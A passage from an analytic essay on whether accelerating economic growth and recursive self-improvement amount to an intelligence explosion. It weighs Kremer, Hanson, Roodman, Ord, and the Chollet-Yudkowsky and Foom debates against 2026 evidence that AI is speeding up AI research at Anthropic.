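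Yakovenko's forecast is much less convincing than his account of the past. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Deaths would have to exceed births by about 75 million a year over that period, whereas births currently exceed deaths by about 70 million.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation of the hyperbola relies on the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A better plough takes the same effort to invent whether a hundred farmers copy it or a million, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. This explanation doesn't require people to form coalitions.

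In his simplest model, output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land. Income per person is then

$$y = A\,p^{\alpha-1}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. More people means less land each, so income falls as population rises. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that people multiply until income is back at subsistence level. With *y* fixed in this way, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology leads to about 3% more people.

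Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a rate *gp*, where *g* is each person's inventiveness. Together the two assumptions give

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so growth is hyperbolic, with *r* equal to 2. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by about 2% a year.

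Many things rose together over this period, so Kremer compared societies that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500, just after Columbus's first voyage.

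Among regions isolated from one another, those with more people had developed more technology. The Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and about one person per three square kilometres. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmania's lacked. The people of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that, if population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order was 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

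Those odds make the test seem stronger than it is. Large regions had advantages other than population. Eurasia had wild wheat, cattle and horses, while Australia had few plants or animals that could be farmed. Tasmania's place in the ranking also depends on the disputed idea that its people lost skills they needed. And five regions give only one ranking, so another cause that favoured large areas would produce the same result. The test still counts against the view that technology advances at a pace unrelated to population or geography.

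In Kremer's simple model, each person is as inventive in 1900 as in 10,000 BC, and growth accelerates only because there are more people. That still counts as a gain in collective intelligence, but it is very different from Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better mind.

### Why did the acceleration stop?

For most of history, the time the world economy took to double fell along a line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century, but it stopped falling around 1960. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing heavily on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that the feedback loop behind this acceleration had depended on turning wealth into people. More food meant more children, some of whom grew up to invent things. Industry weakened this link because growing wealth went increasingly into machines such as tractors, which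 can't invent anything. Then people began having fewer children than they could afford. Alexander adds that AI might repair the loop by letting money buy researchers again.

On this account, the Industrial Revolution was less of a break than it seems. Total output kept to its earlier trend, but technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose. Kremer had already allowed for this in a more general version of his model, in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so population growth eventually declines even though technology keeps improving.

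The number of births can't be the whole explanation, because rich countries have trained a larger share of their people as researchers since 1960. Alexander acknowledges this and suggests that the easiest discoveries had already been made. Roodman makes a similar point about computer chips, which have become more expensive to improve.

Population growth stopped following the hyperbola when families became smaller, but biology would have ended the acceleration within a few decades anyway. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. In von Foerster's equation, each doubling takes about half the time left before population becomes infinite, so the doubling time falls below 20 years in about 1987 and below 10 in about 2007.

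### A curve or a few jumps?

Historians usually describe the rise of farming and of industry as two great breaks, but a hyperbola has none. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) tried to model these breaks mathematically. He called each long period of steady growth a growth mode and fitted several of them to DeLong's estimates of world output, after replacing the oldest figures with newer estimates.

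In Hanson's preferred model, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming doubled every 909 years and became dominant around 4900 BC. Industry doubles every 6.3 years, but it took over so gradually that it would not become dominant until 2020. Farming replaced hunting more abruptly, probably because the two competed for the same land and labour. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

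Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth starts as a small, fast-growing part of a slow economy. From about 1750, for instance, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. The fast part hardly affects the total at first, but eventually makes up most of it. A break in the overall figures can therefore come from something that had been growing steadily for a long time.

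The model implies that if industry was about to become dominant, growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling every six years. That has not happened so far. According to Open Philanthropy, world output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. This makes it hard to put much weight on Hanson's boldest extrapolation, that another change of mode as large as the earlier ones would make the world economy double about every two weeks.

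Roodman took the opposite approach and modelled world output as a single accelerating curve with random shocks. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on $400 a year each ($1.6 billion in total), to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. To check the curve, he fitted it to the data up to a given date and simulated many continuations. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of the simulations, so the nineteenth century looks like a break. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

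The same model predicts the infinity around 2047, with a chance of less than 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never comes. Roodman does not believe this. Such figures describe only how the equation behaves, and the equation does not include falling birth rates or limits of any kind.

A more damaging objection is that the ancient data are too poor to settle the question. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and concluded that they probably come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well.

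Such errors can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. On Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rose from 0.037% to 0.061%. But if the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. That is 50% higher than Kremer's figure, and an error of that size is entirely possible for the ancient world.

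Estimates of output don't provide an independent check on estimates of population. Living standards seem to have stayed close to subsistence for most of history, so economists mostly calculate ancient output from ancient population. An error in the estimated number of Romans therefore carries over to the estimated size of the Roman economy.

Christiano replied to Garfinkel in the discussion below the essay. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but thought that discarding them would leave the question about as open as before. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits poorly after 1500, when the data are good and growth sped up fairly continuously. In his view, people take the idea of sudden revolutions seriously mainly because it is the traditional story.

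Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that Garfinkel tested too narrow a hypothesis. Any *r* above 1 leads to an infinity, not just an *r* of 2, where growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman's estimate of *r* for world output is about 1.55. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave real weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

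Christiano is right that the data since 1500 show acceleration, but they cover only one transition. A smooth curve through one transition cannot show that the same process operated among the first farmers. The evidence for a single accelerating feedback loop is reasonably good for the last three to five centuries and weak for the ten thousand years before that.

### How long does the loop take?

Even if the historical data reliably fit a hyperbola, that would not show that growth was heading for infinity in finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such growth is much harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest. His paper is about AI, but its mathematics applies to any self-reinforcing process.

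Ord replaces *kA*^r with a general function *f*(*A*), which gives the speed of growth at each size. The time needed for a small gain *dA* is *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up all the gains from the starting size to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When *f*(*A*) is *kA*^r, it holds for every *r* above 1, so all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Other functions behave differently. Suppose that

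$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

The percentage growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* grows faster than exponentially. If *u* is log *A*, then *du*/*dt* = *u*, so *u* grows exponentially and *A* is the exponential of an exponential. It becomes enormous quickly but is finite at every date.

Functions like this are rare exceptions as long as growth is continuous. Real feedback happens in steps, because an improvement has to exist before anyone can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If every step takes at least a year, a century has at most a hundred steps. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a century is finite, however large the gains are. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows the same effect in a hyperbolic model, which no longer reaches infinity at a finite date when it is rewritten in steps.

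A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations that take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit within a year, whereas the total for 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. The gains must also add up to infinity, but they don't have to get bigger, since adding 1 each generation is enough.

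Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each trip takes 25 years, and successive trips multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 25 years in the first trip to about 3 in the last, and would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued. Only four trips fit into a century, so *A* grows to 32,768 times its original size in that time, which is huge but finite.

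The fall in doubling times that Alexander describes is therefore not enough for a singularity in Ord's sense. In Kremer's loop, new ideas let people feed more children, who grow up and have ideas of their own. Each cycle takes at least as long as a child takes to grow up, say 25 years. At the growth rates before AD 1, a cycle added about 1% to the population, and at 1960s rates it added more than 60%. The acceleration came from larger gains per cycle, while the length of the cycle hardly changed.

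People can also use existing ideas to develop new ones without waiting for more people to be born, and this loop did get much faster. Farming took thousands of years to spread from the Near East to Britain. By the nineteenth century, an engineer could read about a new machine within months and start improving it. But the engineer still had to understand the machine, build another and test it. Printing and the telegraph removed much of the delay between these steps but did not eliminate the time each step took. Nothing in the historical record suggests that the time needed for the whole loop was approaching zero.

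Ord calculates that if generation time reaches a minimum and each trip still adds a fixed percentage, growth should stop accelerating and become exponential, at a faster rate than before. World output has grown somewhat like this since about 1960, at a fairly steady rate far faster than any before 1800. But falling birth rates and harder discoveries could also explain this pattern. Yakovenko also links the end of hyperbolic growth to human timescales, suggesting by analogy with physics that it had to end once the time over which population grew became as short as a human life.

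The blow-up condition depends on how *f*(*A*) behaves as *A* goes to infinity, so no finite stretch of data can establish it. Ord gives the example of growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. They look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, there is never a singularity. Likewise, a hyperbola fitted to the years from 1700 to 1960 shows that growth sped up a great deal, but it doesn't show how growth would have continued if nothing had intervened.

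### Do people and output measure intelligence?

The record supports part of the historical claim. Growth in population and output accelerated enormously, especially after 1700, and feedback between population and technology is a plausible reason. The acceleration ended in the second half of the twentieth century. Whether it was an explosion of intelligence depends on how well population and output measure intelligence.

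Population is a poor measure of humanity's intelligence, because either population or problem-solving ability can grow without the other. Early farmers far outnumbered the foragers before them but were often shorter and less healthy. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved, and in that time researchers have sequenced the human genome and built the internet. The peak is therefore weak evidence that humanity's intelligence was growing fastest in 1968.

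Income per person understates early technological progress. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) notes that average living standards rose very little for thousands of years, even though technology improved and population increased greatly. If we measured progress by income, we would almost completely miss writing, mathematics and the compass, and would date the whole gain to the last two centuries.

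Energy complicates both measures. Yakovenko found that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in a nearly linear relationship to each other from 1700 to 2000. He attributes the start of the hyperbola to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. People needed knowledge to use coal, but once they knew how to build a steam engine, a second engine added to output without adding much to what anyone knew. Part of the acceleration therefore reflects how much fuel people burned.

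Whether intelligence seems to be accelerating may also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess ratings. A computer's rating may rise by the same number of points each year, which looks like steady progress. But ratings are logarithmic, so the computer's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

In Henrich's model of the collective brain, the gain in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of the number of learners. World population rose about eighteenfold between AD 1 and 1960, but its logarithm rose by only about 15%. Those centuries look like an explosion if collective intelligence grows in proportion to population, but if it follows the logarithm, a society of three billion improves its skills only slightly faster than one of 170 million.

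## Does civilisation improve its own intelligence, and would machines do it differently?

Human growth accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating, and self-improving machines might do the same. The AI researcher François Chollet expects something like this. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that civilisation already improves its own intelligence at a roughly steady pace, and that machines smarter than people will join this process without changing its character. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails, and he responded to Chollet's essay almost paragraph by paragraph in a reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

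### Chollet's argument

Chollet starts from the claim that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent without changing its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not learn to use eight arms, or even survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and had nothing to read, so they would have achieved little.

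Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in language, books, instruments and other people. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that our environment, not our brain, now limits our intelligence.

This external part already improves itself. Mathematicians worked out the theory behind computers, and computers now help people do mathematics. Chollet finds similar loops in many places: robots build better robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their gains. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's improved abilities help to improve it further. If such a loop were enough for an explosion, we should have seen many explosions by now.

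Chollet thinks civilisation has not had an intelligence explosion because an improvement in one part of a system runs into limits in another. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. He judges that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although far more people were working on it. He calls the progress of civilisation "measurably linear".

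He therefore argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilisation as a whole may eventually do so. He expects that AI to be no more able than any of us to build a better one by itself, and civilisation to go on improving at its usual pace with the AI's help.

### Would the argument also apply to chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky replies that Chollet's reasoning, if it worked, would also prove that people can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body, habitat and companions. Yet people have walked on the Moon, and nobody could have predicted that by studying the cleverest chimpanzees.

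Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that people differ too little to test this. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to exist in nearly everyone or in no one. Einstein had much the same mental machinery as his neighbours, and his brain was not a hundred times as large as theirs.

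This refutes the general argument, because a brain's dependence on its surroundings doesn't tightly limit what a better brain could do in them. Chollet's account of history still stands, though, since bigger brains can't explain what changed over the past ten thousand years. Ability seems to depend on brain and culture multiplied together, so improving either can raise it. Washoe the chimpanzee gained little from human culture, and a human brain is of little use to a child who grows up without culture.

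Language models have weakened Chollet's side of this dispute. His best examples are brains cut off from civilisation, such as that of a prehistoric genius, but a model trained on much of what people have written starts with the culture those brains lacked.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that every intelligence is specialised. Yudkowsky's answer uses a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next toss is heads at

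$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads in a row, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 for another head. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would be useless, since the right answer would always be 1/2. But a real coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again, and the rule soon does well with a coin of any bias. A person is more general still, and can see when the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails and predict each one, while the rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads. The theorem averages over mostly patternless worlds, so we can infer little from it about how general a mind can be in ours.

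### Three days of Go

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Unlike earlier versions, which had learned from records of human games, it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game in more than two thousand years. Yudkowsky points out that no person could have done this alone. A single system can therefore outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation on at least one problem, and he asks Chollet to explain why designing AI should be different.

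One possible explanation is that AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a human master but could get it, because a computer can play Go quickly and with perfect accuracy, and the rules settle who has won. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing three games a day almost 4,500 years. Testing drugs on patients is much slower, and nobody could test millions of them in three days.

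AI research lies between Go and medicine. Testing a new training method takes a lot of computing time, but no patients or building sites, and a computer can often score the result. Yudkowsky is right that needing *some* experience doesn't imply needing decades of it. The delay caused by gathering experience has to be measured separately for each field.

### Fast loops and slow ones

Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation contains positive feedback. A nuclear weapon contains it too, because each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The two behave very differently because the weapon's loop takes a tiny fraction of a second and civilisation's takes years. Ord later described this as a difference in generation time.

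He accuses Chollet of a fallacy he calls "precedented, therefore harmless", which is to assume that we can handle something because we have handled other things in the same category. Someone could argue in the same way that a supernova is nothing to worry about, because hydrogen bombs also release energy by fusing light elements and governments have controlled those.

The accusation is fair where Chollet moves from "civilisation improves itself" to "self-improving machines will change nothing". But Chollet also argued that bottlenecks slow self-improvement, and they could slow a fast process as well as a slow one. Yudkowsky needs evidence about how severe the bottlenecks are to dismiss this argument.

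If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with no new laboratories and only today's computers, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times faster. If their computers ran a thousand times faster instead, he would expect progress to be at most five times faster. These are guesses, but even though he allows for a large bottleneck in the first case, the speed-up is still very large.

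Chollet and Yudkowsky are each partly right about the pace of progress. Chollet denied that any complex real system grows exponentially, but world output has, as Yudkowsky points out. Yudkowsky broadly agrees, though, that science has recently advanced roughly linearly. He blames human bureaucracies for this and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He gives no evidence that bureaucracies are the cause. If discoveries have become harder to make, a single agent will have trouble too.

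### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found strong evidence that they are. The team calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

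This looks like good news for Chollet, but the mathematics is less clear. Ord sets out an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If each advance makes the next one harder, the exponent β is above zero, and with a fixed number of researchers, growth falls behind any exponential.

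Now suppose that AI does the research. The amount of research labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software, which is now what *A* measures. Putting *L* = *CA* into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on *A* exceeds 1 and growth is hyperbolic, even with no new computers. Each idea is harder to find than the last, but it also adds enough research labour to make up for the difficulty.

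The history of chips gives a rough value for β/λ. When *A* grows at a constant rate, β/λ equals the logarithm of the increase in researchers divided by the logarithm of the increase in technology. From 1971 to 2014, researchers increased about 18-fold and transistor numbers about three-million-fold, so β/λ is 2.9/14.9, or about 0.2, well below the explosion threshold of 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate about 3, well above the threshold. AI software could resemble either chips or the wider economy. The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so even a low ratio wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

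Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who predict an intelligence explosion carry a heavy burden of proof, since they expect accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits on computing and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess. This point is the weakest, because chess ratings are logarithmic. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, but it applies to claims that growth will continue through many rounds of improvement, and much less to a claim that AI will make research several times faster.

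### Four differences between people and machines

Speed is the most obvious difference. A neuron seldom fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through more than a billion cycles. But a language model performs billions of calculations for each word, so this comparison greatly exaggerates its advantage. A model may write tens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. Amdahl's law limits how much this speed helps. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its pace.

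Copying probably matters more. A person needs about twenty years of education before doing research, and as Yudkowsky remarks, every newborn has to start from scratch. A company can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as its computers allow. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, points out that birth rates determine the number of human minds, while a society can get more artificial ones by investing output in data centres. Alexander thought AI might restore the old growth loop in this way.

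A thousand copies are less useful than a thousand different researchers, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes, like the bloc of voters who copied one person's answer. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose experiments, a team of agents proposed no better experiments on average than a single agent using the same model.

People also exchange information slowly, and Yudkowsky blames this low bandwidth for the World's defeat by Kasparov. Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured 17 languages in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019) and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second on average. The connections between chips in an AI data centre can carry 900 gigabytes a second, nearly 200 billion times as much. That bandwidth is essential inside one model, but separate AI agents don't yet get much benefit from it because they mostly send each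 other written text, much as people do.

Finally, people have almost no access to their own design. Nobody can adjust the connections in a colleague's brain, and a school that tries a new curriculum waits years for the results. An AI model is a file, and engineers can train two versions that differ in one respect and compare them within days. But they still can't read most of a model's design from its billions of numbers, so an AI that works on its successor, much like a human researcher, proposes a change to the training and tests whether it helps.

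### Organisations that improve themselves

A company can plan its own improvement in a way that a civilisation can't. Sebastian Benthall builds on this in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Benthall treats an organisation's computers as part of it, so an organisation can raise money, buy computing power and AI research, and then make better decisions, including decisions about raising money. Benthall concludes that many organisations already exceed human intelligence and are trying to increase their own.

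Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute that became MIRI, had objected that the brains inside an organisation can't grow larger than their skulls allow, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations have warehouses of computers too. They did, but those computers mostly followed detailed instructions, and people still worked out how to improve the organisation. Benthall's description fits an AI company whose models help design the next models much better than it fit the companies of that time.

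A commenter objected that organisations get severely diminishing returns as they grow. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, since a company may gain less from each new employee and still become enormous.

But if companies were good at using their improvements to make further improvements, the best should keep pulling away from the rest, and few have done so for long. *Fortune* magazine published its first list of the 500 largest American industrial companies in 1955, and only about fifty of them were on the 2019 list. Organisations do improve themselves, as the factories that used Kaizen did, but the gains seem to fade or spread to competitors before they compound very far.

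### One workshop or the whole economy?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy of many competitors, as it had with farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought one project might get far ahead of the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from the debate.

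Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the best improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that such a plan could work.

The closest real case he knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

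Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled through time to see modern software. He thinks most tools need a few big insights and then thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of makers and users. His chapter "Is the City-ularity Near?" makes the same point about cities. Few people would believe that a small team could discover the principles of good city design and found a town that improves until it outcompetes every other city, because a good city depends on countless details that no theory of cities supplies. Hanson suspects that good minds also depend on countless details that no theory supplies.

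Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Hanson lists factors that let one competitor win by a wide margin, and Yudkowsky adds "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A computer mouse made an engineer's work easier but didn't improve the engineer's brain, which did most of the inventing. An AI that designs a better AI improves the part that does the inventing.

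This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about AI than Hanson suggests. But the difference doesn't remove the need for thousands of small insights. If an AI project has to get many of them from other people's work, it can't move far ahead of the field in secret.

The last two great changes, farming and industry, support Hanson's view. Both spread to many groups, whereas our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form. He attributes the wider spread to information leaking more easily between competitors. Whether one AI project could pull ahead may depend on how well it keeps its methods secret.

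### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Neither side in 2008 or 2017 could observe an AI system contributing much to AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 11 weeks of access to internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

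*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the models' test scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

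Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. Once the extra computing is counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

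Under this formula, multiplying labour by a thousand speeds up progress by a factor of 45, close to the 50 Yudkowsky guessed in 2017. Multiplying computing power by a thousand speeds it up by a factor of 22, far more than the five he guessed. So limited computing power does hold research back, but in this model faster researchers still produce a very large gain.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. In the same formula, a true 12-fold gain in labour would nearly quadruple progress. METR found a doubling, so either the employees overestimated AI's help or bottlenecks limit progress more than the formula assumes. Earlier in the year, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, noted that Anthropic's staff were adding eight times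 as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 and inferred that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

Writing more code is very different from deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the latter by giving AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. The model or expert designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours.

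Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

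The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration, even though models became much quicker at reaching a good result. A forecaster who looked only at speed would expect an explosion much sooner than one who looked only at the quality of the final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 final submissions by AI models and about 1,600 other experiments for new ideas. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. In 40 hours, both experts and models mostly combined existing methods, which fits Hanson's view that progress draws on small insights from many other people.

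When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by at least half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The result suggests that AI systems doing research depend partly on clear and rapid feedback, as AlphaGo Zero did.

The experiment also tested Yudkowsky's point about bandwidth on a small scale. An older model, Opus 4.8, did no better when it both designed and coded the experiments than when it described them in writing to a second copy of itself. Low bandwidth may be less of a handicap than he supposed, at least for two agents working on a problem that is easy to describe.

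### What has happened to Chollet's forecast?

Part of Chollet's forecast has held up so far, in that AI models still work inside a large human organisation. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An earlier METR assessment, cited in *rTaste*, found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

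The evidence so far goes against his claim that better artificial minds would affect the loop no more than any earlier technology. AI doubled the pace of AI research in about a year, and it is hard to name another tool that did the same for the research that produced it. The speed-up surprised specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

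A single doubling could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain, depending on whether the faster research soon produces another doubling. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its current view. Outsiders can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Hanson expected leaks of this kind of information to keep competitors close together, and Anthropic is trying to stop them.

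Chollet's bottlenecks are easy to find outside the laboratories. In July 2026 Smith wrote that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open for 87 years, but that people still worked and got paid much as before. Productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate. Some of the writers Smith discusses attribute the limited change to regulation and other obstacles to using AI.

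Chollet's more radical explanation now is that intelligence has a natural limit. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind converts information into skill, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He thinks machines will be faster than people and have better memories, but that people can get most of those advantages from their tools.

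Smith thinks Chollet may be right about the limit, since no mind can extract more information than its data contain. But he still expects large gains from machines because people can manufacture more of them. Tools don't give people that advantage, since a notebook can extend a surgeon's memory but can't produce another surgeon.

The lack of change in daily life is also weak evidence about the loop inside AI companies. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors. AI research needs much less rebuilding, because its products are software and its researchers already work at computers. So it could become several times faster before anyone noticed much difference in a hospital or on a building site.

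## Are corporations, markets and states superintelligent agents?

Few companies have turned their improvements into runaway growth, but companies could still be superintelligent already. To be superintelligent, institutions must far outdo any person in nearly every domain. To resemble the machines people worry about, they must also be agents.

### When is a group an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of group agents, which are organisations that we can treat as having their own beliefs and goals and acting on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that any agent must represent how things are, have goals, and act on its surroundings to achieve those goals based on what it represents. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and therefore goes there meets all three conditions. A company can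 meet them too. Its accounts and sales figures represent its situation, its board sets targets, and its staff open or close shops to reach them.

List answers the objection that what a company "wants" is only shorthand for what its managers want by arguing that we have reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without. Economists explain firms by treating them as agents with aims, and political scientists treated the United States and the Soviet Union the same way to explain the Cold War. But treating the pedestrians on a street as a group with a goal doesn't help explain what they do. List calls this justification provisional because a better theory might one day explain firms entirely through the people in them.

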